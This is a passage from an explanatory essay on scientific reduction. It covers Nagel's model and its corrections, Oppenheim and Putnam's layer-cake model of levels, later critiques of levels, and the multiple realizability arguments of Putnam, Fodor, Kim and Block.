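The gas derivation has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. It yields exactly *pV = NkT* only by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other, which is not true of any real gas.

Feyerabend thought that the demand for deduction could hold science back. Observations always have a margin of error, so two theories that contradict each other can both fit them. If scientists accepted only new theories that agree with the old ones, they would reject some of the best. He quoted Ernst Mach on the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids any decrease in the entropy of an isolated system. Mach had noticed that if heat were the motion of elastic atoms, violations of this law should be possible, and he took this as a reason to doubt the atomic hypothesis. Mach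 was right about the implication. In statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of molecules behave, a fall in entropy is extremely improbable for a litre of gas but not impossible. Physicists kept the atomic hypothesis and gave up the idea that the second law has no exceptions. So in Nagel's favourite field, the new theory contradicts one of the most important old laws.

Feyerabend also claimed that a new general theory changes the meanings of the old terms, even those that scientists use to report observations. This claim is less convincing, and it fits badly with his example. If Galileo and Newton had meant different things by "acceleration", their laws would not contradict each other. But they do, since a single experiment with a good enough clock can decide between them.

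### Deriving a corrected law

Many philosophers replied that explanations may be approximate. Feyerabend had expected this reply and was not persuaded, because deduction was the core of Nagel's theory and "approximation" was too vague to replace it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Nagel answered in 1970 that scientists can include approximations among the auxiliary assumptions of a derivation.

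Schaffner (1967), in *Approaches to Reduction*, had already offered a more exact solution. On his account, scientists strictly derive a corrected version of the old theory, not the old theory itself, using bridge laws where necessary. The corrected version has to be strongly analogous to the old theory, predict more accurately in almost all cases, and show why the old theory was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. For falling bodies, the corrected version is the formula with *R* and *h* in it. Schaffner's own example came from optics. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel found formulas for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived slightly different formulas from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and their predictions are very close to Fresnel's.

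Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, developed this into a defence of Nagel's whole approach. In their account, scientists add auxiliary assumptions to the primary theory to get a special version of it, such as *pV* = ⅔*N*⟨*E*⟩. They then use bridge laws to replace its terms and compare the result with the old law.

Nagel had seen that good reductions correct the laws they reduce. If physicists assume that molecules take up space and attract each other, they can derive van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better than *pV = NkT*. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, compressed until each mole (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) occupies one litre, *pV = NkT* predicts a pressure of about 25 bar and van der Waals' law about 22. Nagel thought a reduction that merely recovered *pV = NkT* would not impress physicists much. But he discussed such corrections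 apart from his two formal conditions, which require scientists to derive the old laws unchanged. The later accounts make correction part of the definition of reduction.

That leaves open how close the corrected version must be to the old theory. Tešić reports that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues later required it to share all the old theory's essential terms and to fit the evidence at least as well. They also excluded auxiliary assumptions that imply the old law on their own or that are foreign to the primary theory. These rules prevent some trivial reductions, but they don't limit the size of the correction.

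It is hard to see how any fixed percentage of error could settle whether an old theory is close enough to its corrected version to count as reduced. An error of 0.03% doesn't matter to a builder, but it is far too large for a geologist who looks for ore by measuring tiny differences in gravity. Schaffner's requirement that the corrected theory explain why the old one succeeded is more useful. Newton's theory gives the size of the error in Galileo's law, about 2*h*/*R*, where *h* is height above the ground and *R* is the Earth's radius. Anyone can therefore work out where Galileo's law is safe to use, which would not be possible if the two theories only vaguely resembled each other.

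Close numerical agreement may also not be enough. *Against Rigour* (Franklin, 2026) discusses phase transitions, such as the boiling of water. Thermodynamics defines boiling by a jump in the slope of the free energy (roughly, the energy available for work) as the temperature rises. In statistical mechanics, however, the slope changes smoothly unless the number of molecules is infinite. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the change should be too steep for any instrument to tell from a jump. The corrected theory would then match every measurement but still lack the jump that defines boiling in the old theory.

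The philosopher Robert Batterman counts boiling as a failure of reduction in Nagel's sense. Franklin thinks that arguing over whether the case satisfies Nagel's conditions distracts philosophers from the real puzzle of how molecules produce such an abrupt change. He would drop the formal conditions and call it reduction whenever scientists close an explanatory gap of this kind. Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, is more favourable to formal models. He finds an internal tension in Schaffner's account but values it for drawing attention to the ideals that guide the search for derivations. Franklin's proposal suits the boiling case well, but people may disagree for a long time about whether someone has closed an explanatory gap, whereas they can check a derivation line by line.

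### What happens to the reduced science

Nagel remarked that if physiologists discovered exactly which conditions in the body produce headaches, headaches would not turn out to be illusions. People would still have them, and physiologists would have explained why. Likewise, milk still has a temperature after physicists have explained temperature in terms of molecules.

A successful derivation supports the secondary science, because if the premises are true, the laws derived from them must be true. Evidence for either science can also support the other. Nagel's example was Avogadro's number, which he took as the number of molecules in a litre of gas under standard conditions. Physicists can calculate it from thermal measurements, from Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles suspended in a liquid) and from the structure of crystals, and the results agree. The gas law was an isolated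 fact about gases before the reduction, but afterwards an experiment on crystals could indirectly support it.

Scientists sometimes discard an old theory when a better one arrives. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and their successors explained it by the uptake of oxygen. No small correction turns a release into an uptake, so chemists replaced the phlogiston theory instead of reducing it. By contrast, Einstein's general relativity is more accurate than Newton's theory of gravity but also explains why Newton's theory works so well for most purposes, and physicists still use the older theory where the difference is negligible. A definition of reduction has to distinguish these two cases. The looser definition John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1956 does not, because it requires only that the new theory explain the observations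 the old one explained, and do so more systematically.

Nagel also insisted that a claim about reducibility needs a date. Thermodynamics reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but it does not reduce to the mechanics of 1700. Nagel suspected that biologists who declared that biology could never reduce to physics were often really arguing about which methods biologists should use at the moment. He thought that a reduction could come too early. Botanists who still have to classify the plants of the world would gain little from a chemical theory of life and might lose time over it.

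A reduction also doesn't oblige anyone to work with the primary science. Nagel wrote that even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, the theory of the gene might be the better tool for studying heredity, because the quantum calculations would be too cumbersome and nobody would have the data to start them. Boiler engineers work with temperatures and pressures for much the same reason. A litre of steam at atmospheric pressure contains about 2 × 10²² molecules, too many to track one by one.

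## What was the layer-cake model, and what evidence supported it?

Reducing the gas law to mechanics connects only two theories. To unify all the sciences this way, philosophers also have to say which sciences should reduce to which. In 1958, Oppenheim and Putnam arranged the things scientists study in six levels, from elementary particles to social groups, and proposed that the science of each level could reduce to the science of the level below. Later philosophers called this the layer-cake model.

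### Explaining wholes by their parts

Oppenheim and Putnam used the loose definition of reduction that Oppenheim had worked out with John Kemeny. In full, it sets three conditions:

1. The reduced theory contains terms that the reducing theory lacks.
2. The reducing theory explains every observation that the reduced theory explains.
3. The reducing theory is at least as well systematized. It may be more complicated, but then it has to explain enough extra to make up for this.

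For example, nineteenth-century chemists gave carbon a "valence" of four, which explains why each carbon atom in methane holds four hydrogen atoms. The quantum theory of electrons explains the same proportions, and much that those chemists could not, such as the colours of light that hot hydrogen gives off. Under the three conditions, quantum theory reduces the theory of valence even if nobody can define "valence" in terms of electrons. Nagel's model would require a bridge law for the word.

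In a *micro-reduction*, the things the reduced science studies must also be wholes that break down completely into parts the reducing science studies. If animals consist of cells, and cell biologists could explain everything zoologists explain about animals, cell biology would micro-reduce zoology. Oppenheim and Putnam call a science a "potential micro-reducer" if it studies the right parts but has not yet produced the explanations.

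Oppenheim and Putnam considered micro-reduction, which explains wholes by their parts, the only serious route to a single science. One science can hardly explain another if they have no subject matter in common, and sciences as far apart as physics and psychology share a subject only because the things one studies are parts of the things the other studies. Psychology may reduce to physics, because animals consist of particles, but physics can't reduce to psychology, because it also covers stones, which don't consist of living things.

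### Six levels

| Level | Things at this level | An explanation from lower down that Oppenheim and Putnam cited |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Social groups | Individual choices explain markets |
| 5 | Multicellular living things | Networks of neurons explain memory |
| 4 | Cells | The structure of DNA explains inheritance |
| 3 | Molecules | Electrons explain chemical bonds |
| 2 | Atoms | Elementary particles explain the structure of atoms |
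| 1 | Elementary particles | None |

Oppenheim and Putnam set conditions that any such list of levels must meet. There must be several levels, but only finitely many, with exactly one at the bottom, so that a single science would remain if every reduction succeeded. Everything above the bottom level must break down into things from the next level down, and nothing may have a part from a higher level. The levels must also be natural by the standards of current science. They thought a major theory might be reduced to the level directly below it, but that it would be utopian to expect a reduction that skipped a level.

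Oppenheim and Putnam's plan to connect human behaviour to particles through a chain of short steps depends on micro-reduction being transitive. If psychology micro-reduces to cell biology, and cell biology to chemistry, then psychology micro-reduces to chemistry. Five reductions between neighbouring levels would therefore cover all fifteen pairs among the six levels.

Complete reductions are transitive, but most of the successes they reported were partial, and partial reductions need not be transitive. Suppose neuroscientists explain some habits by how certain neurons fire, and biochemists explain how cells digest sugar. Each explains something at a lower level, but together they don't explain a single habit in terms of molecules.

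### Why the vocabulary has to come first

Micro-reduction can be made far too easy. Oppenheim and Putnam adapted an example from earlier work by Oppenheim and Carl Hempel. Call an atom "Tran" if it belongs to a transparent substance. We can then "explain" why water is transparent by two statements about atoms:

- *A thing is transparent if and only if all its atoms are Tran.*
- *All the atoms of water are Tran.*

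It follows that water is transparent, but nobody has learned anything, because the only way to find out whether an atom is Tran is to look at the water. To exclude such terms, Oppenheim and Putnam gave each level a list of the theoretical terms that scientists normally used for it at the time, and "Tran" is not on the list for atoms. The list for elementary particles contains position in space and time, mass-energy and electric charge.

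Fixing the lists also turns the proposal into a claim that could be false. John Stuart Mill had argued that the laws of society must follow from the laws of individual human nature, since societies consist of individuals. Oppenheim and Putnam found this too vague. Mill is trivially right if "human nature" includes whatever people do in groups, but he may be wrong if it includes only what psychologists can describe in a fixed vocabulary.

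A micro-reduction can fail because the theory of the parts leaves out some of their properties. For example, a theory of atoms that ignores their electrical properties may be unable to explain how they form molecules, and physicists can repair it by adding charge. Oppenheim and Putnam accepted such repairs, but they thought no simple repair would work if scientists found an attribute that mattered only in living things. They therefore presented unity of laws as a working hypothesis, "without claiming that its truth has been established".

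### The evidence, level by level

The evidence for the layer-cake model was strongest in the bottom layers. By 1958 physicists could explain the hardness of diamond, the elasticity of rubber and the main types of chemical bond through atoms and their electrons. They did not yet understand the forces that hold the atomic nucleus together, but they have since explained them through particles called quarks and gluons.

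For cells, Oppenheim and Putnam relied on the model of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick had published in 1953. DNA has two strands joined by pairs of bases, and the shapes of the four bases allow only certain pairings, so each strand determines the other. If the strands separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner, and the cell ends up with two copies. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl confirmed this in an experiment on bacteria published in 1958.

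Two other explanations in their account of heredity have not lasted. Oppenheim and Putnam wrote that the surface of DNA acts as a template on which amino acids line up to form proteins. In fact, cells first copy the DNA into RNA, a related molecule, and then translate the RNA three bases at a time. Oppenheim and Putnam also described Max Delbrück's theory that a mutation is a quantum jump inside a large molecule, but admitted in a note that it had already proved inadequate. Biologists replaced both explanations with better molecular ones, which favours the hypothesis, but it also shows that a plausible molecular explanation can be wrong.

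For evidence about whole animals, they turned to models of the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had designed networks of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. A neuron that fires only when two others fire together represents "and", and with enough such connections a network can solve any problem that can be solved in a fixed series of logical steps. McCulloch and Pitts used about 10,000 elements, far fewer than the 10 billion neurons then estimated for the human brain (the figure is now about 86 billion). Their design ignored the random errors that real neurons make. John von Neumann designed a version that guards against errors by having bundles of neurons repeat each operation up to 20,000 times.

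These designs prove that something built from simple neurons could remember or recognise a shape, but not that brains do it that way. Oppenheim and Putnam called the designs hypothetical and left the testing to physiologists.

Oppenheim and Putnam admitted that the top level was weak. They described established theory about social groups as "still rather rudimentary", so there was little to reduce. Their best case came from economists, who represent a person's choices by a preference function and try to explain markets from many such functions. The results they listed included the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises. This example looks less secure today because Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that market demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even if every buyer has consistent preferences. Economists need further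 assumptions to derive the law for a whole market, for instance about how incomes and tastes vary across buyers.

In sociology they could point only to attempted micro-reductions, such as Max Weber's explanation of political parties partly by the pleasure people take in working under a charismatic leader. But "leader" and "party" are words about groups. Under the rule that excludes "Tran", a real micro-reduction would have to avoid these words or show that they belong to the psychology of individuals.

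Oppenheim and Putnam wrote that success at one pair of levels would be poor evidence for all the others. They gave examples at every level, but none above the cell was convincing.

### Evidence from origins and synthesis

They also offered indirect evidence. If a whole formed when its parts came together, and earlier events cause later ones, it is natural to expect the parts and their arrangement to explain the whole. Single cells lived on Earth before multicellular animals did, and solitary animals lived before social ones. Something similar happens within a lifetime. Slime mould amoebae live separately at first, then clump together into a small slug that crawls towards light.

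Laboratory synthesis is better evidence, because scientists control which parts go in. Researchers in California had mixed protein and nucleic acid from the tobacco mosaic virus. The protein alone was not infectious, but the mixture formed viruses that made tobacco plants ill. Oppenheim and Putnam wrote that building a virus from atoms was "not yet in sight". In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group in New York came close. They assembled the genetic sequence of poliovirus from short pieces of machine-made DNA and used it to produce infectious virus in an extract of human cells.

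Their examples for social groups are weaker. They mention new clubs, trade unions and the founding of Israel, but the founders already had languages, laws and experience of other organisations, so these cases don't show a social group forming from previously unsocial individuals.

A perfect synthesis can show that a whole needs nothing beyond its parts and their arrangement, which counts against vital forces and group minds. But it doesn't by itself explain how the parts produce the whole. A cook can make mayonnaise every time from oil, egg and vinegar without knowing how the oil droplets stay apart. Oppenheim and Putnam called synthesis the strongest evidence for a micro-reduction "short of actually finding the micro-reducing theory".

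### Things that belong to no single level

In a thesis on levels, Baxendale reports that philosophers widely rejected the layer cake long ago as a picture of scientific practice. Many of their objections concern the levels themselves and would apply even if every reduction succeeded.

Oppenheim and Putnam discussed an awkward case, a man in a phone booth. The man belongs to level 5 and the booth to level 3, so on a strict notion of a "whole" the pair belongs to no level. They thought the problem harmless, because a complete psychology and a complete chemistry would together explain how men behave in phone booths.

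But mixtures of this kind are very common. Potochnik and McGill (2012) point out in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* that ecosystems contain waste molecules as well as organisms, and that large molecules between the cells hold tissues together. Even a human body does not break down completely into cells, since it also contains blood plasma and the mineral in bone. Oppenheim and Putnam's rules require everything on level 5 to break down completely into cells, so if they are strictly applied, human beings belong with the phone booth on the level of molecules.

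A defender can repair the layer-cake model by allowing wholes to have parts from any lower level. An ecologist who studies an aquarium, for example, has to consider the fish, the ammonia they excrete and the bacteria that turn it into less poisonous substances together. Dividing wholes into parts still ends in elementary particles, but it no longer passes through the level of each science in turn.

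Things also interact across levels. Some trees produce nearly all their seeds in occasional large bursts, and biologists who study how this evolved have to consider the animals that eat the seeds. Potochnik and McGill point out that one squirrel eats too little to matter, so the relevant relationship is between a single tree and a population of squirrels. They suggest that ecologists think instead about scale, meaning the area or length of time a study covers. Two bird species may avoid each other within ten metres because they compete for nesting sites, but turn up in the same places over ten kilometres because both like coniferous forest. Scale is continuous, so researchers have to discover where one cause gives way to another and can't rely on a list of levels to set the boundaries.

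McGivern and Rueger (2010), in *Hierarchies and Levels of Reality*, look for a similar problem in physics. They object that Oppenheim and Putnam take the relation of parts to wholes for granted, whether or not a reduction succeeds, and they would rather learn about it from the reductions. Their example is heat flowing steadily along a rod. In their model the rod conducts heat well at each atom and badly in the gaps, so the temperature falls gently across the atoms and steeply between them, like a staircase. Physicists can write it as:

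*T*(*x*, *y*) = *T*₀(*x*) + *εT*₁(*x*, *y*) + …

Here *x* is the position along the rod, *y* is the position on the atomic scale, and *ε* is the distance between atoms divided by the length of the rod. *T*₀ is the smooth decline that a thermometer shows, and the later terms add the tiny steps. McGivern and Rueger argue that *T*₀ does not reduce to the atomic description. They add that the formula, read literally, describes behaviour that belongs to neither the large scale nor the small one.

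This example seems weaker than the ones from ecology. As *ε* shrinks, the steps shrink too, and the temperature at every point approaches the smooth line. Only the slope keeps jumping between gentle and steep. A reductionist can therefore recover the thermometer readings from the atomic model by averaging.

### Sciences that span several levels

Oppenheim and Putnam knew that actual sciences don't match the six levels. They called the six "fundamental disciplines" largely fictitious, since physics covers at least the bottom three levels and biology at least the next two. They proposed to describe any real science by six numbers, each measuring how much information the science contains about one level. As micro-reduction progressed, biology would move towards the level of particles.

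Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, add that several sciences often study the same thing. Cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists all study cells, using different instruments. Ecology and neuroscience draw on many fields, and their theories often connect things of very different sizes. Povich and Craver think Oppenheim and Putnam would probably have agreed. The objection counts more against the popular image of one science per layer than against the 1958 paper, because the paper's levels classify things rather than fields of study.

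### Are there levels at all?

In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), William Wimsatt argues that parts of nature, though not all of it, are organized into levels. He describes levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". Things of some sizes, such as atoms and molecules, follow many simple rules, while most other ways of dividing up matter produce few. To show that levels are not just a convention, he imagines grouping particles into pairs, pairs into pairs of pairs, and so on. This scheme would be simpler than any real hierarchy, but the resulting groups would seldom matter to scientists.

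Size helps to explain why levels exist, because it largely determines which forces matter. A speck of dust and a bacterium have little in common, but both jitter in water as molecules hit them. Wimsatt notes that a black hole the size of a bacterium would not jitter, so size isn't the only factor. He also thinks that levels become blurred higher up, as things acquire more ways to interact. In much of psychology and social science he finds "causal thickets", where there are so many connections in all directions that no division into levels works well. If he is right, the layer-cake model is least accurate in these fields, where Oppenheim and Putnam also had the least evidence for it.

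The philosopher Carl Craver goes further and makes levels local to a single mechanism, meaning a set of parts organised to do something together. *Parts and wholes* (Craver 2015) gives the example of an animal learning its way through a maze. The hippocampus, a brain region, contributes by forming a map. Changes in the connections between its cells help form the map, and certain receptor molecules help produce those changes. Each level consists of working parts of the level above. It makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is on a higher or lower level than a filtering unit in the kidney, since neither is part of the other and they do not work together in this mechanism. Povich and Craver also note that the levels inside a star do not correspond to those inside a starfish.

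Angela Potochnik thinks the word "level" no longer helps. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, she argues that parts within parts form "nests" and that nobody can line up one nest with another. A sodium ion may be part of a glass of salt water and then, after an elephant drinks the water, part of the elephant, and it would be odd if the ion's level changed as a result. Craver agrees that levels can't be compared across mechanisms, so he and Potochnik now mainly disagree about whether scientists gain anything by keeping the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* describes the same division in recent work, between philosophers who offer local or minimal accounts of levels and others who doubt that the notion is useful.

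### Unity without levels

Another proposal keeps the aim of unity but bases it on realization instead of levels. Realization is the relation between an activity or property and whatever makes it up in a given case. Povich and Craver's example is a mousetrap. Once something has pressed the trigger, the catch has slid and the bar has completed its swing, nothing more has to happen for the trap to have fired, so the movements of the parts realize the firing. On this proposal, scientists unify their explanations to the extent that they can show how the processes in one science realize those in another, and they can do this without knowing how many levels there are.

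Realization also covers cases that micro-reduction misses. Potochnik and McGill describe a fish that looks like a fallen leaf. Its camouflage depends on its shape and colour, but also on the leaves around it and on predators that hunt by sight. A biologist who looked only at the parts of the fish would not find out why it is camouflaged. Potochnik objects that realization can't provide a new system of levels, because the realizers may be of any size and may lie outside the thing itself. This objection matters little to someone who has given up levels. A greater difficulty is that the list of realizers may be very long and may differ between camouflaged animals, so realization clarifies what unity would be but doesn't make it easier to achieve.

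In *The unity of neuroscience*, Levy (2016) also does not rely on levels. He proposes a "flat" unity, in which neuroscientists explain many different phenomena by the same recurring patterns, such as similar arrangements of connections in different networks.

These objections leave much of Oppenheim and Putnam's view intact. They give no reason to believe in vital forces or to doubt that wholes consist of parts. Transitivity also holds in a restricted form, because explanations can be chained together if each step concerns something that contributes to the activity at the top level. In Craver's example, Eric plays on a championship pool team. His hair is part of him but doesn't contribute to the team's victory, whereas his arm muscles contribute to his shot, which contributes to the victory.

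Reduction then proceeds one mechanism at a time, and it can be as exact as Nagel wished. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the concentrations of ions inside and outside a nerve fibre and how its membrane lets them through. From these measurements and the laws of electric circuits, they calculated the shape of a nerve impulse. Other mechanisms have been harder to explain. Craver reported in 2015 that thousands of researchers had worked for about forty years on long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons that helps to explain memory, and still did not fully understand how it works.

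## Does multiple realizability block reduction?

In 1958 Hilary Putnam proposed, with Oppenheim, that psychology might reduce to the science of cells. In a 1967 paper, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975), he argued against a popular version of that idea, the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. To show this for pain, a scientist would have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and in no creature that cannot feel pain. Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any aliens that can feel pain would all need to share this state.

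Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain, and later experiments support him. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoided a chamber they associated with an injection of dilute acid, and came to prefer one where a local anaesthetic had relieved them. But their nervous system is very different from ours. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago.

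Evolution might still have produced the same physical state twice. Putnam pointed out that octopuses and mammals have evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every mental state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that hunger or some other state has a different physical basis in the two animals. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that one mental state has different physical bases. Putnam had no data on hunger in octopuses, so his argument relied on a reasonable guess about what neuroscientists would find.

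Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, meaning a state defined by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other states. For example, when a ticket machine that takes two coins has received the first, it is in a state in which the next coin will produce a ticket. An old machine may use a lever to hold that state, and a new one may use an electric charge. If pain is like this, psychologists could find laws that apply to both humans and octopuses, even if neuroscientists can't.

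### Why money is not a physical kind

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to economics and the other special sciences. His main example is Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value but one contains more valuable material, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. In 1965, for instance, the United States stopped putting silver in new dimes and quarters, and within a few years the silver ones had nearly vanished from circulation. In colonial Virginia, where tobacco served as money, planters tended to pay with their worst leaf.

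Fodor's argument against reducing this law to physics goes as follows:

1. A reductionist needs bridge laws that match each term of Gresham's law, such as "monetary exchange", with a physical term, and also a physical law that connects those physical terms.
2. Laws connect natural kinds. The physical terms must therefore pick out physical kinds and not arbitrary collections, such as everything that somebody has carried to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower.
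3. Some people pay with strings of shell beads, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. Physically these events have little in common, and a physical description that fits them all would be a long list joined by "or".
4. Even if a simple physical description happened to fit every payment that anyone ever makes, this would be a coincidence. A bridge law would also have to hold for every form of money that people could have used.
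5. So there is almost certainly no bridge law for "monetary exchange", and no single physical law corresponds to Gresham's law.
6. Each payment is nevertheless a physical event and obeys the laws of physics.

Fodor did not regard this as a proof. Money could turn out to be a physical kind, but he thought that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

The last two steps are compatible because types differ from tokens. The word "banana" contains six letter tokens but only three letter types, "b", "a" and "n". Token physicalism is the view that every particular event, such as one person's toothache this morning, is a physical event. Type physicalism is the view that every kind of event that appears in the laws of any science is a physical kind. Fodor accepted token physicalism and rejected type physicalism. He was convinced that many physiological psychologists were committed to reduction only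 because they had confused the two.

Fodor could also explain why laws like Gresham's have exceptions. Someone who means to hoard her silver quarters may have a stroke and spend them by mistake. A physiologist can explain this exception, which an economist can ignore. If exceptionless bridge laws tied Gresham's law to an exceptionless physical law, Gresham's law could have no exceptions either. But if money takes many physical forms and people have many kinds of brain states, some combinations of the two may fail to produce hoarding without violating any law of physics.

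Donald Davidson reached a similar position by a different route in his 1970 essay "Mental Events". He argued that we cannot attribute beliefs and desires one at a time. If a woman takes an umbrella, we can infer that she expects rain only if we also suppose that she wants to stay dry, and we adjust such guesses together until she seems broadly rational. Physicists follow no such rule when they measure mass or charge. Davidson concluded that no strict (exceptionless) law links mental kinds with physical kinds. He also held that mental events cause physical ones, and that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two. Since he thought only physics has strict laws, he inferred that mental events must also have physical descriptions, which gives token physicalism. This argument would work even if all brains were alike. It has less force against a reductionist who accepts bridge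 laws with exceptions, as most laws outside physics have.

Fodor's argument also leaves a gap because it applies to reductions that need bridge laws, which Oppenheim and Putnam's definition does not require. Physics might in principle satisfy that definition by separately explaining each payment economists observe. That would replace one sentence about hoarding with millions of derivations, and it is unclear whether the much wider reach of physics would make up for the added complexity. Fodor suspected that looser definitions of reduction had the same defect as the strict one, but he did not try to show it.

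### Bridge laws with "or" in them

A reductionist could accept the long list. The bridge law for pain would then be that a creature is in pain if and only if it is in a certain human brain state, or a certain octopus brain state, and so on. Putnam wrote that this reply "does not have to be taken seriously", but he did not explain why.

Fodor used two laws as an example. Sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and friction produces heat. It follows that if a plant is in sunlight or two things rub together, the result will be carbohydrates or heat, but nobody would call this a third law of nature. Fodor concluded that joining kinds with "or" does not generally produce a new kind, and that a bridge statement containing such a list is usually not a law, even if it is true.

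Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asked why a bridge statement has to connect kinds, since a derivation works as long as the statement is true. Fodor's argument was also circular, as he had admitted. He explained natural kinds as the groupings that appear in laws, then argued that the lists of physical realizers could not appear in laws because they were not kinds.

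Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, agreed that Fodor had not justified the ban on lists, and added that even an infinite list might be acceptable. He thought part of the dispute was about how to use the word "reduction". Suppose neuroscientists explain why injured humans become anxious, and give a quite different explanation for injured octopuses. They have explained every case of the law that injury causes anxiety, but they have no single explanation that covers both animals.

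A list of all the physical forms of money has another weakness, which resembles the problem with calling atoms "Tran" if they belong to a transparent substance. Before adding an item, a physicist would have to ask an economist or look at what people accept as payment. Block makes the related point that if physicists had to do psychology to find the right statements, deriving psychological laws from those statements would explain less than one might wish.

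### Reducing one species at a time

David Lewis thought Putnam's argument attacked a claim no reductionist needed to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he compared the case to a lottery. The statements "there is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem to contradict each other until we add that there is one winning number per week. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses.

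Physicists already accept this for temperature, which has a different physical basis in a gas and in an oven that contains only radiation. Several philosophers, including Patricia Churchland, have used such cases to argue that multiple realizability is no barrier to reduction. But physicists also have a general definition of temperature:

1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*

Here *S* is entropy and *E* is energy, with the volume held constant, so temperature depends on how much a system's entropy rises when it gains a little energy. The definition applies to both the gas and the oven, which is why the same word fits both. Nobody has found anything comparable for pain. Temperature therefore better supports the claim that a property with many physical bases can still have a unified physical theory than the claim that scientists can do without such a theory.

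Kim developed Lewis's idea into what he called local reduction, which restricts each bridge law to one type of creature: if something is human, it is in pain if and only if it is in a certain brain state. Terence Horgan objected that the physical basis of a belief might vary from person to person, or even within one person's brain. Kim had two answers to this kind of worry. He pointed out that neuroscientists look for patterns that hold for most members of a species, and seem to find the search worthwhile. And if people did turn out to differ greatly, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain. The second answer defends physicalism, but it offers little to anyone who hoped to unify the laws of the sciences, because a bridge law that covered only one person for a short time would be of little use in a theory.

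Block had raised a different objection in 1980, asking what makes human pain and octopus pain both pain if they are different brain states. Kim answered that they have similar causes and effects, and that people who think of pain as a functional state can't require them to have anything more in common.

### The trouble with jade

Kim then turned multiple realizability against the special sciences themselves. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures, though people long thought it was one. Suppose a geologist has examined a million pieces of jade and found them all green. If every piece was jadeite, the geologist has learned nothing about the colour of nephrite. We therefore can't reliably generalize from some jade to the rest. Philosophers say jade is not projectible, and Kim thought a grouping must be projectible to appear in scientific laws.

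Block illustrates the reasoning with a medical example. Doctors have treated 50,000 arthritis patients with ibuprofen, and all of them improved. Each patient also has "arthritis or lupus". If the doctors could generalise over that invented condition, they could conclude that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps people with lupus, without having treated any lupus patients.

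Kim used pain as an example. Suppose a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of a long list of physical states. If those states together form a proper kind, a reductionist can use them in a bridge law. If they are too mixed to form a kind, then pain is not a kind either, because it occurs exactly when one of them does. Kim preferred the second conclusion. On this view, there could be a science of human pain and a science of octopus pain, each reducible to the biology of its own species, but no science of pain in general. "Pain" would be a useful concept that does not correspond to any single property in the world.

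Fodor replied in 1997 that jade and pain are different cases. Nothing but jadeite or nephrite could be jade, so jade is just two minerals with one name. Pain has no such fixed list, since a creature made of silicon might feel it. Block thought this made things worse for Fodor, because generalising over a list that has no end is even harder. Fodor also held that evidence can support a statement about pain without supporting the equivalent statement about the list. That is plausible, since scientists generalise about pain without knowing the list, but it does not explain what entitles them to do so.

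Block's explanation is better. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of, and others on what it does. Block expects the second sort to carry over from one physical form to another, particularly where evolution or human design has favoured the same result. For example, secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that both cause sleep. If secobarbital were the only sleeping drug researchers had tested, and it caused cancer, they would have no reason to expect the same of diazepam. But they could safely infer that people shouldn't drive after taking diazepam, because that follows from its causing sleep. Gresham's law seems to concern the second sort of property. The disappearance of silver quarters is some evidence about what people would do with good and bad tobacco, because hoarding depends on what people want and not on the chemistry of silver.

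In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Loewer (2009) found a deeper difficulty in Fodor's position. Fodor agreed that the laws of physics determine what every particle does, or at least its chances of doing it. This includes the particles in coins, hands and brains, so the laws of physics also settle whether people hoard silver. It is then hard to see what Gresham's law could add. Fodor admitted in 1997 that he did not know why there is anything except physics. According to Loewer, Fodor liked to tell a story in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and lets them choose any physics that makes those laws hold.

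Loewer calls this view "immensely implausible". He contrasts it with a more modest one, on which the special sciences use terms from outside physics to describe patterns that physical laws produce. Economists would still need their own concepts and evidence, but there would be no economic laws over and above the physical ones. The example of money fits this modest view. Fodor's observation that payments have no common physical description gives us a reason to keep the word "money", but no reason to think that physics leaves anything undetermined.

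### How much multiple realization is there?

Figdor uses "multiple realizability" for possible cases, such as aliens, and "multiple realization" for actual ones. Since the late 1990s, several philosophers have argued that actual cases are rarer than Putnam and Fodor assumed.

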